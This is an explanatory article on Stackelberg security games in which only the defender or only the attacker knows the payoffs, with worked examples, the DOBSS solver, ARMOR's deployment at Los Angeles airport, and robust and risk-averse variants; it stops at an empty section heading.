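# Security games with one-sided information: when only the defender or only the attacker knows the whole game

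## What a security game is, and what it means for one side to know more

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect everything of value, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. The model took its present form in the 2000s. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, traces its use from checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport to air marshals, port patrols and wildlife protection. An attacker can learn a fixed schedule and work around it, so the defender randomises and must find the best probabilities.

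In the basic version, both sides know the whole game, meaning what every outcome is worth to each of them. Real defenders and attackers seldom know that much. A police force can estimate what it would lose from a bomb in a given terminal but have little idea what the bomber wants. A thief may know exactly what he wants but not which vault is full. In a game with one-sided information, only the informed player knows the payoffs of both sides. The uninformed player knows only its own payoffs, or has only a probability estimate of which game it is playing. How much the uninformed player loses from this ignorance depends on whether it is the defender or the attacker, and on what each side can watch the other do.

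### Targets, guards and payoffs

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) models a defender with m guards and n targets, where n is larger than m. (The literature calls guards, checkpoints and patrol cars "resources".) The attacker picks one target. Each target i has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes i and meets a guard, the defender receives a reward r_i and the attacker a penalty P_i. If no guard is there, the defender receives a penalty p_i and the attacker a reward R_i. The model requires only that r_i > p_i and R_i > P_i, so a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A "reward" may be zero or negative, since a bomber stopped at the gate can still do damage. A second guard at the same target doesn't change the payoffs, and neither do guards at targets the attacker doesn't strike.

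That last assumption keeps the mathematics small. Five guards and twenty targets allow 15,504 different postings, and a full description of a random plan would need a probability for each. But because only the attacked target matters, the defender can describe its plan by the probability c_i that target i has a guard. This list of probabilities, c, is the coverage. Each c_i lies between 0 and 1, and together they cannot add up to more than m. If the attacker strikes i, the expected payoffs of defender and attacker are

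u_d(c, i) = c_i r_i + (1 − c_i) p_i

u_a(c, i) = c_i P_i + (1 − c_i) R_i

A defender still has to turn these probabilities into postings for a particular night. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, do this with a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, which breaks any feasible coverage into a weighted mixture of definite postings. The method can fail when one guard protects several targets at once, as an air marshal does on an outbound flight and the return. Suppose there are four targets and two guards. One guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4; the other can cover either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each guard splits its time evenly, the probabilities at every target add up to 1, as full protection would require, but the guards cover only three targets on any night. When guards differ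 and targets are linked in this way, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no method is likely to solve all large cases quickly.

Researchers do not have access to the target values that determine payoffs in real deployments, according to Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), whose tool *GUARD* builds test games from public maps, census records and animal-tracking data. Many experiments therefore draw payoffs at random, which makes the defender look more effective than it would be in practice. Krever and colleagues prove that with one guard, T targets and losses drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the defender's expected loss is at most of the order of 1/√T. With enough targets, one guard does nearly as well as a guard at every target, which is unrealistic for a place like an airport.

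### Commitment and the attacker's reply

The defender moves first, choosing a coverage and keeping to it, perhaps for months. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, but cannot know where the guards will stand on the day of the attack. A mixed strategy that the first player fixes and the other observes before acting is called a commitment. Games with this order of play are called Stackelberg games, with the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower.

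An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* gives a small example of why moving first and in the open can help the leader. The leader chooses a or b, the follower chooses c or d, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b half the time each, the follower earns 1/2 from c and 1 from d, so it plays d and the leader averages 4.5. Raising the probability of a to 2/3 makes the follower indifferent between c and d, and the leader averages 4⅔ provided the follower still picks d. This advantage is general. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and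 Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in Nash equilibria, where neither player commits and each strategy is a best response to the other.

The proviso about d is part of the standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best commitment, the follower responds optimally, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is its Stackelberg value. The tie rule can greatly affect that payoff. Sinha and colleagues work out a game with four targets and two guards whose equilibrium coverage is (0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.66). Against this coverage the attacker expects exactly zero from every target, but the defender expects −0.5 if the attacker strikes target 1 and about −4.7 if it strikes target 4. Under the tie rule, the attacker strikes target 1. The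 defender can bring this about without relying on the attacker's goodwill by guarding target 1 very slightly less, which makes it the attacker's strict favourite and barely lowers the defender's payoff.

The defender computes the equilibrium by solving one linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, for each target. For target t, the defender assumes the attacker will strike t and finds the feasible coverage c that maximises u_d(c, t). The coverage must also make t a best choice for the attacker, so u_a(c, i) ≤ u_a(c, t) for every other target i. If no feasible coverage does this, the defender discards t. After solving all n programs, the defender keeps the coverage with the highest payoff.

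*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) describes a software package that handles the two-level problem more directly, letting the user write the defender's problem with the attacker's problem nested inside it, under the same tie rule. On one randomly generated game, the optimised coverage cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with spreading the guards evenly, though the caution about random payoffs applies to that figure.

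Each of these programs contains the attacker's payoffs. A defender who does not know them can fall back on its maximin strategy, which gives the best payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. Finding this strategy takes a single program, which does not use the attacker's payoffs and chooses the coverage c that makes the smallest of the numbers u_d(c, i) as large as possible.

### Two targets and one guard

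Gan and colleagues illustrate the difference with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and loses nothing otherwise. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, and nothing from a guarded target.

Take first a defender who knows all of this. Suppose the strike is to fall on A. The defender wants c_A as high as possible, but A has to remain at least as attractive as B:

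3(1 − c_A) ≥ 1 − c_B

The guard is always at one target or the other, so c_B = 1 − c_A and the condition becomes 3 − 3c_A ≥ c_A, or c_A ≤ 3/4. At c_A = 3/4 the defender's payoff is −1/4. The program for B has the reverse condition, 1 − c_B ≥ 3(1 − c_A), so c_B can be at most 1/4, where the defender's payoff is −3/4. The program for A gives the defender the higher payoff, so the equilibrium coverage is (3/4, 1/4). The defender gets −1/4 and the attacker gets 3 × 1/4 = 3/4.

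Now suppose the defender knows only its own payoffs. It loses 1 if either target is hit while unguarded, so its expected loss is 1 − c_A from a strike on A and 1 − c_B from a strike on B. It minimizes the larger of these losses by covering each target with probability 1/2, which guarantees an expected payoff of −1/2. The attacker does care which target it hits, and it strikes A.

| Coverage (A, B) | Attacker's expected gain at A | Attacker's expected gain at B | Strike falls on | Defender's payoff |
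|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3/4, 1/4) | 3/4 | 3/4 | A, by the tie rule | −1/4 |
| (0.74, 0.26) | 0.78 | 0.74 | A | −0.26 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 3/2 | 1/2 | A | −1/2 |

Ignorance costs the defender 1/4 and doubles the attacker's gain. The middle row shows how cheaply the defender can do without the tie rule.

In this game the informed defender makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, while the uninformed defender makes an attack on either target equally bad for itself. The difference between the two coverages depends on how differently the players rank the targets. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with one guard and three targets. The attacker values the targets equally, while the defender earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at them and nothing for a miss. The maximin coverage is (6/11, 3/11, 2/11), which puts most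 of the guard's time where a catch is worth least, and it yields 6/11. A defender who knew that the attacker was indifferent would cover each target about a third of the time, with slightly less coverage on the third target so that the attacker chose it, and would earn very nearly 1.

One advantage of the maximin coverage is that its guarantee holds even if the attacker makes mistakes. With coverage (3/4, 1/4), the defender loses 3/4 on average if the attacker mistakenly chooses B, which is more than the uninformed defender's worst-case loss of 1/2. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies attackers who choose each target with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where a λ of zero means choosing at random and a very high λ means choosing almost perfectly. The defender's best achievable payoff was lowest at a λ of about 0.5. An attacker who made some mistakes therefore did more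 damage than a flawless one, so a Stackelberg value is not a worst case, even for a defender with complete information.

### Who knows what

Renault (2018) defines lack of information on one side as the case in which all players but one know the game perfectly. Security games that fit this definition differ widely, depending on which side lacks information and what it doesn't know.

Suppose the defender knows everything and the attacker knows only its own payoffs. In the standard model, this doesn't put the attacker at a disadvantage. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out that the defender needs the attacker's payoffs to work out its commitment, while the attacker only has to look at the coverage and pick its best target. In the game with A and B, the attacker compares 3(1 − c_A) with 1 − c_B, and neither expression includes the defender's losses. Only the tie rule depends on the defender's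 payoffs, and the defender can remove the tie with a small shift in coverage.

The attacker can do without knowing the defender's losses only if it can see the coverage. If it cannot, neither side sees the other's choice before moving, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-target game, the guard still spends 3/4 of its time at A, but the attacker now has to strike A and B equally often, since otherwise the defender would gain by moving the guard to the likelier target. Those equal odds follow from the defender's losses, which this attacker does not know. The defender's payoff also drops to −1/2, because it can no longer count on the strike falling on A. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove that the defender's Stackelberg coverage is also a Nash equilibrium strategy whenever a guard who can protect a set of targets may also protect any part of that set. Under that condition,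 the defender can use the same coverage without knowing whether the attacker can see it.

In the reverse case, which produced the loss of 1/4, the attacker knows everything and the defender knows only its own payoffs. *Non-Zero-Sum 2-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Known-Own Payoffs* (Shalev, 1994) studies repeated games of this kind. The uninformed player fully knows its own payoffs, but the other side's payoffs still matter to it because they determine what the other side will do. The problem is common in practice because the two sides' interests are seldom exact opposites. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues cite work by Bier, who observes that an attacker may consider the cost of mounting the attack or a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Knowing the defender's payoffs gives the attacker no further advantage in a single round, where it simply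 responds to the coverage it sees. It helps once the defender tries to learn from the attacker's behaviour, because the attacker can then act as if it had other payoffs and predict how the defender will adjust.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so a player who knows the game is zero-sum and knows its own payoffs can find its opponent's by reversing the signs. In such a game, the maximin coverage is also the Stackelberg coverage, and one side can know more than the other only if the uninformed player is unsure of its own payoffs. *Full Information on One Side* (Sorin and Zamir, 2015) treats the simplest version, in which one player knows the true state of the world and the other knows only how likely each state is. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) applies the same structure to a defender and an attacker who move resources over several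 periods. The defender has a separate plan for each possible state, while the attacker has to find a single plan that does well on average over all of them.

Here the coverage can reveal what the targets are worth. Suppose one of A and B is worth 3 to both sides and the other is worth 1. Only the defender knows which is which, and the attacker thinks the two cases are equally likely. If the guard always stands at the valuable target and the attacker cannot see the guard, the attacker gains 1/2 on average, because half the time it picks the guarded target and gains 0, and half the time it picks the other and gains 1. An attacker who can see where the guard spends its time works out which target is valuable, strikes the other, and gains 1 every time. An attacker who already knows its own payoffs learns nothing about the targets' worth from the coverage.

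### Types, priors and beliefs

Game theorists long had no workable way to analyse such situations. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress. A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs must form an expectation about them, then about what the attacker expects the defender's payoffs to be, then about what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end.

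Harsanyi's solution was to add a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws each player's type from a probability distribution that everyone knows. In a security game, a type is one possible set of payoffs. Each player learns its own type but not the other's, much as card players know the deck but not each other's hands. Because the players know all the rules, including the lottery's odds, standard methods can handle the game. With one-sided information, only one type is in doubt. The informed player knows it, and the uninformed player starts with the lottery's odds as its prior.

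The device assumes what Harsanyi called consistency, meaning that all the players' beliefs could have come from the same lottery. This is a strong assumption for a police force and a terrorist cell. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs are not consistent.

Once play begins, the uninformed player revises its prior by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a type is its old probability, multiplied by the chance that this type would have done what the player has just seen, and divided by the overall chance of seeing it. The result is the player's belief. The game with A and B can serve as an example. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be of the type that gains 3 at A and 1 at B, or of an even-handed type that gains 1 at either. The defender plays (1/2, 1/2). The first type is then certain to strike A. The even-handed type is indifferent, and suppose that it tosses a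 coin. The overall chance of a strike on A is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the defender sees one, its belief that it faces the first type rises from 1/2 to

(1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3

A strike on B would bring the belief down to zero, because the first type never strikes there. The two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances of 3/4 and 1/4, average to 1/2, which is the prior. Bayes' rule always makes this average equal the prior, so even a player that expects to learn something cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average.

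The new belief changes what the defender should do if the same attacker will strike again. At a belief of 1/2, the defender could do no better than −1/2. At 2/3, its best coverage is (3/4, 1/4). The first type then strikes A and the even-handed type strikes B, so the defender's expected payoff is −1/4 × 2/3 − 3/4 × 1/3 = −5/12. The defender gains only if the attacker chose its first target without considering what the defender would infer from it.

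## Airport checkpoints and attackers of unknown type

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. That November they also began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. The police did not know whether they would face a well-financed terrorist group, a smuggler or an amateur. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how ARMOR represented this uncertainty as a game in which the attacker knows its own type and the police have only a prior probability for each type.

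### What ARMOR scheduled

For each time slot, the police choose which inbound roads will have checkpoints. Each type of attacker knows how often each road has a checkpoint, and either picks a road or decides not to attack. The dog-patrol game has the same form, with terminals in place of roads.

The payoffs depend on the chance that a checkpoint on a given road catches the attacker, the damage an attacker can do by that road, and the attacker's capability. Heavy traffic makes a catch less likely, so traffic volume is one of the program's inputs. The researchers based the other inputs on what they could learn from the airport police. The game is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity. The police lose more to a well-financed attacker than to an amateur, so they know their payoffs against each type of attacker but not which type they face. The model has only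 one type of police force, so it leaves out anything the police alone might know, such as a weakness in one terminal.

The number of attacker types in use is secret. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, report that the police considered four the minimum. The published comparisons of schedules use two.

ARMOR computes a probability for every combination of checkpoints and then draws the schedule at random. If there are two checkpoints and three roads, and the third road matters little, it might choose roads 1 and 2 with probability 70% and each of the other two pairs with probability 15%. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint when they have specific intelligence. If they forbid road 3, the program always picks roads 1 and 2. Frequent overrides would therefore destroy the randomness, and ARMOR warns officers who force a very unlikely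 combination or forbid a very likely one.

### What a prior is worth

ARMOR's model is a Bayesian Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to one mixed strategy without knowing the attacker's type. The defender's payoff is the average over types, weighted by the prior. The usual tie-breaking rule applies to each type.

The game with one guard and two targets, A and B, can show why the prior matters. As before, the defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and nothing otherwise. With probability q, the attacker is a type that gains 3 from hitting A unguarded and 1 from hitting B unguarded. With probability 1 − q, these gains are reversed. The defender knows q and its own payoffs.

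Let c be the probability that the guard is at A. As before, the first type strikes A as long as c ≤ 3/4. By symmetry, the second type strikes B as long as c ≥ 1/4. Between these limits each type strikes the target it values more, and the defender's expected payoff is

−q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = −q + (2q − 1)c

Outside the limits both types strike the same poorly guarded target, and the defender loses more than 3/4.

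For q = 0.8 the payoff is −0.8 + 0.6c, so the defender makes c as large as it can. The best coverage is (3/4, 1/4), which gives a payoff of −0.35. A defender who knew the type would get −0.25 against either type, and one who used the maximin coverage (1/2, 1/2) would get −0.5.

| Prior probability q of the first type | Best coverage (A, B) | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/4) | −0.5 |
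| 0.8 | (3/4, 1/4) | −0.35 |
| 0.95 | (3/4, 1/4) | −0.275 |
| 1 | (3/4, 1/4) | −0.25 |

At q = 0.5, the prior does not help the defender do better than maximin. Above 0.5, the best coverage no longer depends on q, although the payoff does. A defender with a rough prior will therefore often choose the right coverage, but one who is wrong about which type is more common does badly. For example, a defender who believes q is 0.8 when it is actually 0.2 chooses coverage (3/4, 1/4) and gets −0.65, which is worse than the maximin payoff.

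The rarer type gains most from the defender's ignorance. Against coverage (3/4, 1/4), it attacks B for an expected payoff of 3 × 3/4 = 9/4, three times what it would get if the defender knew its type. The more common type's expected payoff is 3/4, the same as under full knowledge.

### Why several types make the problem hard

Against a single attacker type, the defender solves one linear program for each target and keeps the best result. With several types, the defender needs one for each combination of responses, such as "type 1 strikes A, type 2 strikes B". Four types with eight options each have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, and ten such types have more than a billion.

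The Harsanyi transformation, an older method, turns the Bayesian game into an ordinary one by treating each combination of actions, one for each attacker type, as a single action of a single attacker. The largest dog-patrol game at LAX had 784 actions for the police and 8 for each attacker type. With four types, the transformed payoff table would have more than three million cells.

A cleverer method cannot remove the difficulty in general. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) cites a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard. One way to see why is to turn a known NP-hard puzzle into such a game. The puzzle is to choose k people from a group so that no two of them are enemies.

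Give the leader one action for each person. Let the follower have one type for each person and one for each pair of enemies, all equally likely. Every type has a good action, which pays the leader 1, and a bad action, which pays the leader 0. The follower's own payoffs are as follows:

- For a person's type, the good action pays 1 if the leader plays that person and 0 otherwise, while the bad action always pays 1/k. This type chooses the good action only if the leader plays that person with probability at least 1/k.
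- For a pair's type, the good action always pays 1/k, while the bad action pays 1 if the leader plays either enemy and 0 otherwise. This type chooses the good action only if the leader plays the two enemies with a combined probability of at most 1/k.

Probabilities add up to 1, so at most k people can have probability 1/k or more. To get the good action from k people's types and from every pair's type, the leader must play k people with probability 1/k each, and no two of them can be enemies. A fast method for finding the best commitment would therefore also solve the puzzle.

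### The DOBSS program

ARMOR finds its probabilities with DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which Paruchuri and colleagues developed. DOBSS avoids listing the combinations, though it still takes exponential time in the worst case. Each type chooses its own response, and the defender's payoff is a weighted sum over types, so the program can keep a separate payoff table for each type. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that this gives the same optimum as the transformed game.

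Let π_l be the prior probability of type l. If the defender chooses posting i and type l chooses target j, the defender receives d_l(i, j) and the attacker a_l(i, j). The program has three sets of variables:

- x_i is the probability of posting i.
- y_l(j) is 1 if type l strikes target j and 0 otherwise.
- b_l is the highest expected payoff available to type l.

The defender maximises

Σ_l Σ_i Σ_j π_l d_l(i, j) x_i y_l(j)

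The x_i are non-negative and add up to 1, and for each type exactly one y_l(j) equals 1. It is enough to consider definite targets, because if an attacker is willing to randomise between targets, each of them must be a best response. A further constraint, for every type l and target j, ensures that the chosen target really is a best response:

0 ≤ b_l − Σ_i a_l(i, j) x_i ≤ M(1 − y_l(j))

M is a large constant. The left-hand inequality makes b_l at least as high as type l's expected payoff from every target. For the target that type l strikes, y_l(j) = 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the payoff from that target must equal b_l. For every other target the right-hand side is M, which is so large that the right-hand inequality imposes no restriction.

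The product x_i y_l(j) still makes the objective nonlinear. A mixed-integer linear program can restrict some variables to whole numbers, but all its expressions must be linear. DOBSS therefore replaces each product with a new variable, z_l(i, j) = x_i y_l(j), the probability that the defender chooses posting i while type l strikes j. The objective becomes a weighted sum of the z's. For each type, the z's must add up to 1, and those for target j must add up to at least y_l(j). Since one y_l(j) is 1, all the probability goes to the target that type strikes.

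The defender cannot see the attacker's type, so it must use the same probabilities against every type. DOBSS recovers x_i by adding z_l(i, j) over all targets j, and requires the total to be the same for every type l. It then substitutes these totals for x_i in the best-response constraints, which makes the program linear.

In the two-target game with q = 0.8, the solution is x = (3/4, 1/4), and the first type strikes A while the second strikes B. The types' best payoffs are b_1 = 3/4 and b_2 = 9/4. The defender loses to the first type when the guard is at B, so z_1(B, A) = 1/4, and to the second when the guard is at A, so z_2(A, B) = 3/4. The objective is −0.8 × 1/4 − 0.2 × 3/4 = −0.35, as before.

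### How fast the solvers run

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a guard patrols a few houses and a robber of unknown type chooses one to rob, and Pita and colleagues summarise the results. The tests compared it with two earlier methods, one that solved a linear program for each combination of responses and one that searched for the best Nash equilibrium. With three houses and eight or more types of robber, neither earlier method finished in 30 minutes. DOBSS took less than ten seconds with up to 14 types. With up to five houses, the earlier methods failed even with few types.

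On the LAX dog-patrol games, each with 784 police actions and 8 attacker actions per type, DOBSS handled all four attacker types within 80 seconds. The method that solves one program per combination could handle only two types within the 20-minute limit. A third method, ASAP, also avoids the Harsanyi transformation but gives only approximate answers. Paruchuri and colleagues found that it often failed to produce a feasible answer on larger problems.

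DOBSS still uses a variable for every posting, and the number of postings grows quickly with the number of guards. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) avoid this by working directly with the coverage. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has thousands of flights a day to consider, and its marshals must fly out and back. An and Tambe explain that its scheduling system, IRIS, uses an algorithm called ASPEN because DOBSS cannot handle so many possible schedules.

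Other solvers use branch and bound to reduce the work that comes with many attacker types. They assign targets to the types one at a time and compute an upper bound on the defender's payoff from each partial assignment. If the bound is below a payoff already found, they discard every combination that begins with that assignment. This search made exact solutions orders of magnitude faster to find, though the problem remains NP-hard.

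### Evidence from the airport

Pita and colleagues first compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform schedules, which gave every action equal probability. In a game with one checkpoint and two attacker types, where the second type had probability 0.9, ARMOR's schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform schedule scored −2.112. For dog patrols on a Friday, ARMOR's schedule with three dogs scored 1.37, while a uniform schedule with six dogs scored −1.47.

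These scores use the same payoffs that ARMOR optimises, so its schedule could not have scored lower than the uniform one. The size of its advantage is informative only if the payoffs are right. Pita and colleagues state the same condition, writing that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled".

In a test with two attacker types and two checkpoints, ARMOR's probabilities hardly changed as the prior probability of one type went from 0.1 to 0.9. The two-target game shows how this can happen, because its best coverage is the same for every q above 0.5. But that coverage switches suddenly at q = 0.5, so the stability at LAX may not carry over to other payoffs.

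The evidence from the field is weaker. Before ARMOR, the police would use a checkpoint one day and leave it out the next, a pattern an observer could learn. Under ARMOR, one checkpoint's share of the placements in a fixed shift rose from about 5% in one week to 24% in the next. All the published shares are multiples of 1/21, which suggests only 21 placements a week, few enough for chance to produce large swings.

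Jain and colleagues report that by January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. They made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. A police chief told a congressional committee that LAX was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier and cited ARMOR as a key factor. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment, so the arrests may not have been due to the schedule. A lack of attacks is also weak evidence that ARMOR works, because the attacks it is designed to prevent are very rare anyway.

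### Doing without a prior

Police officers may be unable to put a probability on each type of attacker, but may find it easier to give a range for each payoff, such as "between 2 and 4". Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, cites two approaches that start from such ranges. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) studied security games with payoff intervals, and Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) studied how to minimise regret.

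With a worst-case objective, the defender chooses the coverage that gives it the highest payoff when the attacker's true payoffs are the most damaging ones in the intervals. For any coverage c, each target i gives the attacker an expected payoff between a lower limit L_i(c) and an upper limit U_i(c). The attacker can always get at least the largest of the lower limits, so it might strike target i only if U_i(c) is at least that large. The defender's worst-case payoff from c is its lowest payoff among the targets that meet this condition.

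Suppose the attacker gains 1 at an unguarded B and between 2 and 4 at an unguarded A. If the guard is at A with probability 2/3, the attacker expects at least 2/3 from A and exactly 2/3 from B. It strikes A, with a tie only if its gain there is 2, and the defender gets −1/3. If the guard were at A more often, an attacker who gains only 2 there would switch to B, and the defender would lose more than 2/3. The best worst-case coverage is therefore 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B. Knowing only the range of the attacker's gain at A, the defender still does better than the maximin payoff of −1/2.

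A wider interval can remove the benefit. If the attacker's gain at A could be anything from 1/2 to 4, the defender doesn't know which target the attacker prefers, and the coverage that does best in the worst case is again (1/2, 1/2). The worst-case objective gives no weight to the chance of doing better against an attacker who strongly prefers A.

Minimax regret takes account of such missed opportunities. The regret of a coverage, for one possible set of attacker payoffs, is the payoff the defender could have had by knowing them minus the payoff it actually gets. The defender chooses the coverage whose largest regret is as small as possible. In symbols, with θ for the attacker's payoffs, V(θ) for the defender's Stackelberg value against them and t(c, θ) for the target the attacker strikes, the problem is

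minimise over c the maximum over θ of V(θ) − u_d(c, t(c, θ))

With the same interval from 1/2 to 4, a defender who knew that the gain at A was 4 could cover A with probability 4/5 and get −1/5. A defender who knew that the gain was 1/2 could cover B with probability 2/3 and get −1/3. If the guard is at A with probability c, the regret is 4/5 − c against an attacker whose gain is 4 and c − 1/3 against one whose gain is 1/2. These regrets are equal at c = 17/30, where no gain between 1/2 and 4 produces a larger regret.

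| Coverage (A, B) | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2), from the worst-case objective | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| (17/30, 13/30), from minimax regret | −0.567 | 0.233 |

A defender who minimises regret accepts a slightly worse worst case to stay closer to what full knowledge would have given. In larger games, a computer can approach this solution by finding the best coverage for a short list of possible attackers, searching for the attacker that would cause the most regret under that coverage, adding it to the list, and repeating. A large regret also shows where more information would help, and Nguyen and colleagues combined the method with further questions to experts.

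The defender can also assume something between a single prior and no prior. Sinha cites Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022) on commitments that protect against uncertainty about the attacker's utility model. A simple version in the two-target game is to assume only that q lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Coverage (3/4, 1/4) still gives the best guarantee, a value of at least −0.45.

### Guesses and ties

All these methods depend on someone's estimates. A police force that cannot put an exact number on a payoff may also be unable to give reliable upper and lower limits for it, and the method guarantees nothing if the true payoff lies outside those limits. Outside researchers cannot check the estimates because they cannot see the real target values.

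At the best coverage, a small error about an attacker's payoffs can sharply lower the defender's payoff. In the two-target game with q = 0.8, coverage (3/4, 1/4) leaves the first type indifferent between A and B. If that type really gains 2.9 at A instead of 3, it expects 0.725 from A and 0.75 from B, so it strikes B. Both types then strike B, and the defender's payoff falls from −0.35 to −0.75.

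Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that such ties almost always occur when the best commitment is mixed. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They show that for almost all pairs of payoff tables, the best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so the leader keeps improving it by moving the probabilities in one direction. The leader stops at a pure strategy or at the point where the follower is about to switch responses. A mixed optimum therefore normally lies where the follower is indifferent between responses.

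Bulinski and colleagues also study how much the leader loses if the follower chooses the wrong response. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum at which this loss is at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, so a mixed optimum with only a trivial loss is unlikely. The theorem does not cover every security game, because the payoffs in these games depend only on the attacked target and whether it has a guard, and so are not independent random numbers. Zero-sum games are also always stable. But defenders most need to randomise in security games, and the tie in the two-target game is unstable in this sense.

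The usual reply, which An and Tambe give in *Game Theory for Security*, is that the defender can always move slightly away from the tie. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to its optimal payoff even if the follower breaks ties against it. Bulinski and colleagues accept this result but add that constraints on the guards' schedules may rule out the necessary change, and that a commitment very close to the tie is still vulnerable to a follower who makes a small mistake.

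How far the defender should reduce its coverage of A depends on how wrong its estimates might be. With q = 0.8, covering A with probability 0.74 lowers the defender's payoff only from −0.35 to −0.356, and the first type then keeps striking A as long as its gain there is above about 2.85. To protect against a gain as low as 2, the defender would have to reduce the coverage of A to 2/3, which lowers its payoff to −0.4, a moderate loss.

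Gan, Han, Wu and Xu define this margin formally in their robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower may choose any response whose payoff is within δ of its best, and the leader plans for the one that is worst for the leader. With δ = 0.1, the defender in the example keeps coverage of A just below 0.725 and gets about −0.365. Bulinski and colleagues consider such methods necessary when the best commitment is mixed, but note that the methods do not scale to large games.

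### Attackers who avoid risk

Sinha takes a different route, in which ties can disappear because the attacker dislikes risk. In this model, some condition of the environment, such as where a herd of elephants is, remains unknown until both players have chosen. Each player judges the resulting gamble by its own attitude to risk. Sinha's main example is entropic utility. If a gamble X pays X_k with probability p_k, its value is

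−(1/θ) log Σ_k p_k exp(−θ X_k)

A player with a larger θ is more averse to risk. An even chance of receiving 0 or 1 is worth 1/2 to a risk-neutral player, but only about 0.14 to a player with θ = 5.

Suppose the environment has two equally likely states. Target A gives an attacker a payoff of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and target B does the reverse. The model averages over the attacker's own randomisation within each state, so an attacker who strikes each target with probability 1/2 gets an expected payoff of 1/2 in both states. At θ = 5, this is much better for the attacker than striking either target alone. Such an attacker strictly prefers to randomise, and a small change in coverage shifts its probabilities slightly instead of switching it to another target.

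Sinha proves that, under two conditions, the attacker's best response is unique and changes continuously with the defender's coverage. The first condition concerns the attacker's attitude to risk, and entropic utility satisfies it. The second rules out certain cases in which different mixtures of targets give identical payoffs in every state. When both hold, it does not matter whether ties are broken for or against the defender. Two common risk measures, conditional value at risk and mean-semideviation, can fail the first condition, and ties can then remain. Computing even an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard in this model.

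Sinha tested the model on 1,592 GPS records of elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The tool built by Krever and colleagues grouped these records into ten targets, which two patrols defended. As the attacker became more risk-averse, it spread its strikes over more targets, and the defender moved coverage towards the places where elephants appeared most often.

Sinha then computed coverages from the first 70% of the records and tested them on the rest, letting the attacker adapt to the later data. Accounting for risk brought the clearest gains when the attacker's θ was 5 and each patrol could guard only one target. The gains were close to zero when patrols could visit several targets. The risk-aware coverage never did noticeably worse than one that ignored risk.

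This approach does not replace a prior over attackers. The defender still needs to know the attacker's payoffs in each state, and also its attitude to risk. If the attacker is indifferent to risk, the ties return. The defender would also have to estimate θ from expert judgement or the attacker's past strikes.

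## Finding out an attacker's payoffs by watching its responses

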